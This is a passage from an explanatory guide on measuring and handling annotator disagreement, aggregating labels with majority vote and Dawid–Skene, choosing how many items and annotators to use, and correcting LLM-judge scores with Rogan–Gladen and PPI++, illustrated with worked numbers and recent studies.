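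| Cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show some items twice | Annotators contradict themselves even on easy items |
| Unclear instructions | Run a pilot, revise the guidelines, test on new items | Agreement rises |
| An ambiguous item | Collect written reasons | Annotators describe different readings of the item |
| Different knowledge or values | Compare groups of annotators | People agree within groups but not between them |

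Unclear instructions are often the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair software with a visual interface, two reviewers labelled the same 32 records of agents at work. They always agreed on whether the agent had seen the relevant behaviour on screen. They agreed less on labels for the stages of its work, and many of those disputes were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown". A sentence in the guidelines could probably have prevented most of them. Rechecking the 110 fields where the reviewers differed changed only 17 of the main annotations.

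The pilot should include someone who did not help to write the guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether texts showed stigma, and all three agreed on 62% of items. In the next round, with a newcomer among the three, this fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced annotators may have developed habits that weren't in the written guidelines, or the newcomer may have had a broader idea of stigma. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right, so the next step would be to ask all three for their reasons.

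Written reasons are especially good for identifying ambiguous items. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected them for a task in which people read one statement and judge whether another is true. Annotators who chose different labels had often judged different parts of the sentence, so they were effectively answering different questions. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label for different reasons, which no agreement coefficient would reveal. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied the same kind of task and found that two annotators whose reasons fell into the same category were very likely to give the same label.

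Collecting annotators' reasons for every item is slow, but disagreement between models can help identify which items to start with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people. It attributes this to ambiguity in either the text or the instructions, and a person still has to read the item to see which is ambiguous.

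Comparing groups involves measuring agreement within and between them, as well as comparing their average ratings. If nurses agree with nurses and doctors with doctors, but the two groups often disagree, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. James cites work that found people in different countries differed widely in which English posts they labelled as hate speech. To test whether a disagreement comes from knowledge or values, a team can supply a fact that one group may be missing, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and have both groups label the item again. Disagreement caused by missing knowledge should disappear, while disagreement over how much risk a patient may choose to take probably won't.

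### When people disagree with themselves

Repeating items helps detect carelessness and shows how consistent an annotator's honest judgments are. Qiu and colleagues gave each annotator three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the answers swapped. For similarity of meaning, 19 of the 24 repeated ratings matched the first, and none moved by more than one point. The annotators also gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 attention checks. Carelessness therefore can't explain much of the low alpha for meaning. The annotators seem to have had fairly steady standards that differed between people, although some may have remembered their first rating because the gap was so short.

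A longer gap gave a less flattering result in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 of the choices without seeing what they had said before:

| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
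| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 95% interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%, so those choices may have been little better than chance. The overall rate is what we would expect if each choice matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with the same settled preferences who were equally inconsistent would also agree only 68% of the time. So annotators who agree on two choices in three may still have the same preferences.

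Even experts can be inconsistent when the task is interpretive. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports that one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story, using seven labels such as "exchange" and "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them was not the reason. In two of the myths, the attempts tended to start the same function one step earlier or later, which kappa counts as disagreement.

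At the high end of the range, an annotator parsing the grammar of medieval Latin documents for *Correction as Annotation* (2026) made the same decisions 99% to 100% of the time when labelling nearly identical phrases weeks or months apart. Such phrases are the easiest items to label consistently.

Annotators' standards can also shift together over time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Selection probably explains part of this, since many of the texts were rescored because the first scores had clashed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a first round of labels as what annotators really think.

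### Agreement without correctness

Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong, just as cost was a repeatable but biased measure of patients' need.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows how misleading agreement can be when no correct answer is available. Seven raters (a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five models) read 90 astronomy research questions, along with summaries of later papers. They decided whether the later work had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

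| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |

The models agreed with each other more than with either human rater, except that GPT-4.1 agreed slightly more with the professionals (0.26) than with GPT-4 Turbo (0.20). Agreement between the two newest models was 0.60, so a team that measured only that pair might have missed the models' generally lower agreement with humans.

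These figures could mean that the models are right and the people unreliable, or that the models share a mistaken reading of the labels. The highest kappa in the study came from two models that almost never used the label "answered", which suggests that their agreement reflects a shared habit more than accurate judgment. Mao blames the labels, which left raters to decide how much progress counts as an answer. That is plausible, but two human raters, one of them a non-expert, are too few to establish how well experts could agree.

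GPT-4.1 gave very consistent judgments when Mao reran it on the same material, with a kappa above 0.9. But in a separate test of correctness, Mao gave it papers that belonged to a different question, and it still judged that they engaged with the question 20% of the time. Even a very consistent model judge therefore needs checking against trusted labels.

### How often do people prefer the same answer?

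Developers collect many labels by showing people two model answers and asking which is better. Recent rates of agreement vary widely:

| What people compared | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Answers to general prompts, with ties allowed | Nearly 80% |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% |
| Research ideas, with ties allowed | 44% |

*TaP* (2025) measured agreement on which answer is more helpful, using a sample of 300 prompts, and cites 60% to 75% as the range for comparison. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), agreement on which argument is more persuasive was barely above the 50% expected by chance, with an alpha of 0.118. People evidently find it easier to agree on helpfulness than on persuasiveness.

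In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators agreed exactly in 44% of comparisons and chose opposite winners in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one had a preference and the other called it a tie. Two model judges agreed exactly in 82% of comparisons, but they chose opposite winners in about 7%, only slightly less often than people did. Much of the apparent gap between people and models therefore came from disagreement about when to declare a tie. Forcing annotators to choose a winner would have turned many of those ties into nearly random labels.

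*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on clear preferences, which were 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed quality checks. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the model performs on close calls, which made up most of the data.

More careful annotation would not remove all of this disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples from each of two preference datasets and found that people often wanted different things. Some preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, even though annotators as a group tend to favour length. They also differed over formatting, taste and how much background knowledge to expect of readers. Refusals were another frequent source of disagreement, both when one answer refused and the other complied and when annotators had to choose the better of two refusals.

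## Combining annotators' judgments and choosing how many to collect

The simplest way to combine several annotators' labels for the same item is a majority vote. It works well if the question has one right answer, the annotators are about equally skilled and better than chance, and their mistakes are independent. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such annotators this rises to 94.2%, and with nine to 98.0%.

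Majority vote is less reliable when one label is rare. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) studied the case of two labels and equally skilled annotators who are as likely to mislabel one kind of item as the other. They showed that no other method can beat majority vote as long as the annotators' error rate is lower than the rarer label's share of the items.

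Suppose 5% of a medical assistant's answers are unsafe, and three doctors, each with a 20% error rate, check every answer. If two doctors call an answer unsafe and one calls it safe, the odds that it is unsafe are (5/95) × (0.8/0.2), or about 0.21 to 1, which is a probability of 17%. "Safe" is therefore the better guess, even though most of the doctors said "unsafe". The company may still want someone to look at the answer, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

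In one of Purificato and colleagues' simulations, 20% of the items had the rarer label and annotators were wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators was right on 78.6% of items, which is worse than the 80% achieved by giving every item the more common label. The best possible method was right on 84.1%.

### Weighting annotators by their errors

Majority vote also ignores differences in skill. Suppose annotator A is right 90% of the time and annotators B and C are each right 60% of the time. A answers yes to a question, and B and C answer no. If the errors are independent and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, A's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The final odds are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1 for yes, even though the majority answered no. If only one item in ten were a yes, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and finish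 at 4 to 9, so no would be the better answer.

Usually nobody knows how accurate the annotators are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate their error rates without knowing the true answers. Their problem was compiling patient records. The method gives each annotator a table with a row for each true label, showing how often the annotator assigns each possible label to such items. It then works as follows:

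1. Give every item a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and use them to estimate how common each label is and to fill in each annotator's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item. For label k, multiply k's overall share by each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave if k were true, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
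4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, so that an item with an 80% chance of yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Stop when the numbers settle.

Patterns of agreement contain information about annotators' skill even when the true labels are unknown. Suppose annotators A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and half the items are truly yes. A agrees with B on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and with C on the same share, while B and C agree on only 52%. If each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit all three figures. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 fit equally well, so the method requires assuming that most annotators are better than chance.

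The tables also capture bias. If a cautious doctor calls many safe answers unsafe, an "unsafe" label from that doctor is weak evidence, while a "safe" label is strong evidence. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator who says yes 90% of the time whatever the truth has no effect on the result, because their yes is equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how difficult each item is.

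A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much the tables can help. Three annotators from a pool of twelve labelled each item. Two of the twelve were adversarial, and the annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Giving each annotator one weight for overall reliability did no better than majority vote, because one weight can't represent two different error rates. When the pool had no adversarial annotators and errors didn't depend on the true label, Dawid–Skene's lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

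Results on real data are more mixed. Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowd workers to label the meanings of 45 words in sentences, and collected 20 to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, 80% of the inferred labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. Each inferred label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from trained students. But the probabilities come from the same model that inferred the labels, so their accuracy depends on that model's assumptions.

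In Purificato and colleagues' tests, Dawid–Skene scored 94.0% on one dataset, compared with 90.5% for majority vote. On another dataset, which had two equally common labels, Dawid–Skene scored 50.2% and majority vote scored 88.7%. Two related methods also fell to chance level on that dataset, so the cause may well be a software fault. Whatever the cause, a team should compare the combined labels with a trusted sample (a small set of items labelled with special care) before relying on them.

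### Mistakes that annotators share

Dawid–Skene treats agreement as a sign of skill, so it goes wrong when annotators agree for another reason. Suppose B and C learned the task from the same misleading guide. Each is still right on 60% of items, but they are now both right on 55% and both wrong on 35%, so they agree with each other on 90%. Each still agrees with A on 58%. The accuracies that best fit these agreement rates are 95% for B and C and 59% for A.

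When A says yes and the other two say no, the method now gives odds of more than 200 to 1 for no. The true odds are nearly 6 to 1 for yes, since A is right and the others wrong on 31.5% of items (0.9 × 0.35), while A is wrong and the others right on 5.5% (0.1 × 0.55). Correct error rates would not necessarily fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example where a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even with every annotator's correct error rates.

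Adding more annotators may not help either. Suppose a guideline misleads people on 10% of items, so that each annotator is right 30% of the time on those items and 80% of the time on the rest. As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, because a large group is almost always wrong on the misleading items. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the remaining error equals the share of cases in which a shared cause pushes the whole group below chance. If a shared cause makes items harder but keeps everyone above chance, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

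Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in nine model judges from seven model families. In the main test, they decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

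Adding more judges with the same correlation φ could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%.

Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many contested items, so some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable minority readings. Such readings can't be the whole explanation, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher calculation, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. A team adding one more opinion should therefore get it from someone with different training, or from a person if the others are models.

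### One label or the whole spread of answers

These methods all assume that there is a right answer. People may still disagree about toxicity, safety or offence after a team has clarified the instructions and removed careless work.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually detailed record of such disagreement. In the United States, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers later excluded 19 raters for poor work. The majority's verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%.

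Which annotators are right depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If a company wants to know whether a reply breaks its written policy, the policy determines the correct answer, and people who know it well should assign a single label. A crowd's majority vote could miss many violations. Factual questions, such as the correct dose of a drug, also have answers that don't depend on how many annotators get them right. In both cases, extra annotators are useful only for finding the correct answer, and when annotators disagree, at least one is mistaken.

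If a company wants to know how users will react, it should keep the distribution of annotators' answers instead of reducing them to a single label. A reply that 95% of people find offensive would cause much more trouble than one that 55% find offensive, but both get the same majority label. The annotators who disagree with the majority may also be the people a remark is about.

A distribution of ratings describes only the people who gave them. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of annotators across age and ethnic groups, so the shares in DICES are not estimates for the American public. They also say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error.

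The choice of label also changes the metric. Suppose 60% of people call a reply unsafe, and three models each classify it many times. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the people's most common answer. Total variation, as some of the studies below define it, adds up the absolute differences between how often the model and the people give each answer, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible score.

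| Share of the model's answers that are "unsafe" | Matches the majority? | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |
| 45% | No | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 |

The first and second models score the same on accuracy and the third scores lower, although the third is closer to what people think. But if the reply is unsafe under a written policy, the second model is the best of the three.

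### More items or more annotators per item

A team that can pay for 1,000 judgments could have one person label each of 1,000 items, or 20 people label each of 50. Researchers call the number of items N and the number of annotators per item K. If the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of "unsafe" ratings across all replies, and different people label each item, the variance of the estimate is:

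variance between items / N + variance within items / (N × K)

The variance between items reflects how much the replies differ from one another, and the variance within items reflects how much people differ over the same reply. A fixed budget fixes N × K, so the within-item term can't change. The between-item term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one annotator per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that, for rankings of systems, rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

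One annotator per item is a bad choice for total variation. With one human answer and one model answer per item, the distance is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't. On the reply that 60% of people call unsafe, a model that reproduces people's views perfectly differs from a random person 48% of the time, for an average distance of 0.96. The model that says "unsafe" 95% of the time differs only 41% of the time, for an average distance of 0.82, so the worse model looks better. Adding more items of this kind would make the wrong result more certain. With ten answers from people and ten from each model, the average distances are about 0.35 and 0.70, which ranks the models correctly.

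Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the best split by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human ratings and simulated two AI models, one that answered as people do and one with random noise mixed in. Then they searched for the smallest budget that could tell the two apart with a p-value of at most 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) With 30% noise, they found:

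| Dataset | Accuracy: judgments needed | Best K | Total variation: judgments needed | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 judgments in total, almost always with more than 10 annotators per item. Based on this, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for comparing models with the majority vote and more annotators for capturing the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few.

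Evaluators shouldn't copy the larger values of K in the table, because they leave too few items. A budget of 1,000 judgments with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers a single tweet. One tweet was enough in the simulation because the fitted model made the tweets nearly interchangeable and added the same proportion of noise to each. Real models tend to fail on particular topics, which a test with eight items would probably miss. Pandita and colleagues also did not collect new data to check their results. The case for more than 10 annotators per item is strong when a metric depends on the spread of opinion, but much weaker for simple accuracy.

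### When the same people label many items

These simulations treat each judgment as if it came from a different person. In practice, each annotator labels many items, and a strict annotator is likely to be strict on all of them. If 40 people each rate 125 conversations, the 5,000 judgments reflect only 40 people's standards.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues took this into account in a May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings in two ways, either drawing new annotators for each item or drawing annotators once and keeping each person's ratings together. On DICES, with accuracy as the metric and 5,000 judgments, the p-value rose from 0.019 with the first method to 0.045 with the second. The higher value is still below 0.05, but it is the lowest the second method gave at that budget for any K they tried.

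For a smaller difference between the models (20% noise), the analysis that ignored annotators' identities needed 25,000 judgments on DICES. The analysis that tracked them found no significant difference in accuracy even with 50,000. On the toxic comments, which the same people had labelled in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of judgments needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A total of 1,000 judgments therefore seems too low for many real projects.

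In the follow-up, the advice to use few annotators when measuring accuracy also did not hold for every dataset. The best K was 1 on the toxic comments but 40 on DICES. One likely reason is that when opinion is closely divided, one person's answer is a poor guide to the majority's. The best K therefore depends on the data as well as the metric, and a pilot is the safest way to find it.

### Setting N and K from a pilot

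*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends estimating N and K by simulation before collecting the full dataset. A team could do it like this:

1. Choose the metric and the smallest difference that would change a decision. The company with the medical assistant might switch to a new model only if it were at least three points more accurate.

2. Run a pilot that resembles the main study. For example, 20 annotators could each label the same 50 randomly chosen items, with an anonymous identifier attached to every label. If the main study will divide items into batches, the pilot should too. The team should deal with careless work and unclear instructions at this stage, since otherwise it will pay for extra annotators to average out a fault that it could have fixed. If the metric compares distributions, it should also collect repeated answers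 from the models.

3. Simulate the candidate designs. For each N and K, draw N items and K annotators at random with replacement, keeping each annotator's labels together. Build in the smallest difference that matters between two models, and test whether the study detects it. After about 1,000 repetitions, the share of successes shows how dependable the design is. Repeating the exercise with two equally good models shows how often it would declare a false winner.

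4. Pick the cheapest design that succeeds often enough, say 90% of the time. A new item may cost far more than another judgment. If an item costs a and a judgment costs b, the best K for estimating an average is √((a/b) × (variance within items / variance between items)). With equal variances, a medical question that costs $45 to write and $5 per judgment calls for three annotators. If items are free, one is enough. This formula doesn't apply to total variation, for which the team has to rely on the simulation.

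5. Collect the data in stages. Resampling 20 annotators can't show how the next 80 would differ, so the team should repeat the simulation once it has perhaps a third of the labels. If each item has one right answer, it can send the remaining judgments to the items that are still in doubt. Any change to N or K should depend on how precise the results are and not on which model is ahead, because stopping when the favourite leads would make a chance lead look real.

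## Correcting a score when the grader makes mistakes

Careful human labels often cover only a few hundred answers, so many teams use a model judge to grade the rest of a test. The judge's pass rate is a biased measure of accuracy. But if people label a sample of the answers it has judged, the team can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the score.

### From pass rate to accuracy

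A judge that passes or fails answers can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a model's true accuracy is θ, some of the passes go to correct answers and the rest go to wrong answers that the judge didn't catch:

expected pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives θ × J + (1 − specificity), where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

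true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 has a J of 0.60, so it shrinks a ten-point difference in accuracy to six points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

Suppose the company with the medical assistant is choosing between two models. The judge catches 70% of model A's wrong answers but 50% of model B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing.

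| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 68% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.38 / 0.60 = 63% | 0.20 / 0.40 = 50% |

B is 2 points ahead on pass rate and 13 points behind on accuracy.

The company would have missed this if it had measured the judge's specificity only on A's answers and used 0.70 for both models. B's corrected accuracy would then be 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%, and its apparent lead would grow from 2 points to more than 3. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both pass rates and divides both by the same J, so as long as J is positive, it widens the gap but cannot change which model is ahead. To correct a wrong ranking, the company has to measure the error rates separately for each model.

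### Applying the correction

1. Draw a random sample of each model's answers and have people label them with care. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which may have pulled people's labels towards it.

2. Run the judge on the same answers, with the same prompt as in the main test, and calculate its sensitivity and specificity for each model.

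3. Run the judge on the full test and correct each model's pass rate with that model's own error rates.

4. Calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty of both samples.

For the last step, Lee and colleagues use this variance, along with small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on n test answers, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and the trusted sample contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. Another option is to redraw both samples at random many times and see how much the corrected score varies. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, does this.

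If the company has 1,000 judged answers and 200 trusted labels for each model, the formula gives 63% ± 10 points for A and 50% ± 16 points for B. A's lead is 13 ± 19 points, so the company can't yet be confident that A is better. Even with unlimited judged answers, the margin on the lead would be about 17 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the trusted labels.

These intervals are wide but reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the error rates it has on model A, using 1,000 test answers and 200 trusted labels, and repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few levels where the raw score happened to be nearly right.

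The same paper also shows how to divide a labelling budget between correct and wrong answers. If this judge passes 90% of a model's answers, the trusted sample should contain about five correct answers for every wrong one, because the model's score then depends mostly on how the judge treats correct answers. A team can only approximate this ratio, since it doesn't know which answers are correct until it has labelled them.

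### Are the trusted labels enough by themselves?

The company can estimate accuracy directly by counting the correct answers in a random trusted sample. With 200 labels for each model, the margin is about 7 points for A and for B, which is narrower than the margin after correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the trusted sample to measure the judge's errors but not the model's accuracy.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge gives a more precise result than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can grade unlimited answers, J has to be at least 0.71, so both rates must be above 85%. The model's true accuracy also can't be too close to 0% or 100%. With both rates at 90%, the corrected judge is more precise for models whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

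Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers. On its data, none of the seven judges tested was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so whether a judge is good enough also depends on the task.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the trusted labels and uses the judge to improve them. Its tuned version, PPI++, has this formula:

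estimate = share correct in trusted sample + λ × (pass rate on the rest of the test − pass rate on trusted sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the trusted labels. Suppose 60% of model A's answers in the trusted sample are correct, and the judge passes 66% of that sample but 68% of the remaining answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest of the test, so the estimate should be above 60%. With 200 trusted labels and 1,000 other answers, the best λ for A is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 60 + 0.53 × 2 ≈ 61.1%.

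These are the 95% margins for the company's two models, using the same numbers of answers and the standard large-sample formulas:

| Method | Model A | Model B | A's lead of 13.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.7 | ±16.0 | ±18.7 |
| Trusted labels alone | ±6.7 | ±6.9 | ±9.6 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 | ±6.4 | ±8.4 |

With PPI++ or the trusted labels alone, the company could conclude that A is better.

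When J is low, PPI++ reduces λ towards zero and relies mainly on the trusted labels, while Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies every error in its inputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, so J was 0.2. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

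Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, treating a random 10% of the votes as the trusted sample. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen gave nearly useless 90% intervals for Claude's win rate, 76 to 96 points wide, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. But the 40 to 50 trusted votes in each comparison would alone have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have added anything.

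*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how PPI++ can do worse than using the trusted labels alone. A team has to estimate λ, the weight given to the judge's scores, from the same few labels it uses to correct the score, and errors in λ add noise. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ is more accurate than n trusted labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50, so a moderately good judge will usually meet it. The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In one test with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. To fix this, a team can split the labels in half, estimate λ on each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two results.

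PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of each model's own answers to the test in question. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, so the trusted sample can have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test. When Lee and colleagues fixed a model's accuracy at 50% on the test and varied it from 25% to 75% in the trusted sample, prediction-powered inference became biased and Rogan–Gladen did not. The simulation held the judge's behaviour constant, however. Real judges often treat different models differently, so error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to later models.

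For very small trusted samples, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

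### Why the same judge has different error rates

Shen and colleagues note that judges are sensitive to the wording of their prompt and to the position of an answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes how judges can also be overconfident about answers from their own model family. Judges also commonly prefer long answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length can penalise quality if the longer answers are better. If two models differ in length, style or family, their J is likely to differ too.

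A scorer's error rates can also change when the same models receive different prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.916. But its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable replies it flagged, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. With only 48 replies per prompt, chance could explain much of that range.

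A larger comparison on matched cases gave clearer evidence. According to the scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the user expressed certainty that they knew the answer than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. A more careful rater put the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Because this rater was a language model, the result shows that the two graders disagreed about the effect but doesn't show which was right.

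### A correction that made the ranking worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a team corrects two models' scores using judge error rates measured on only one of them. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points better, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the weaker model. When J was 0.6 on the stronger model, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++, which had labels from both models, stayed fairly accurate throughout.

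The same problem arose with real models on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response. Mistral Large then judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the answer key to provide trusted labels for a third of the questions and to measure true accuracy on the rest. In biology, the judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The estimates below are medians from repeated resampling, so the leads don't exactly equal the differences between the columns.

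| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | – |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

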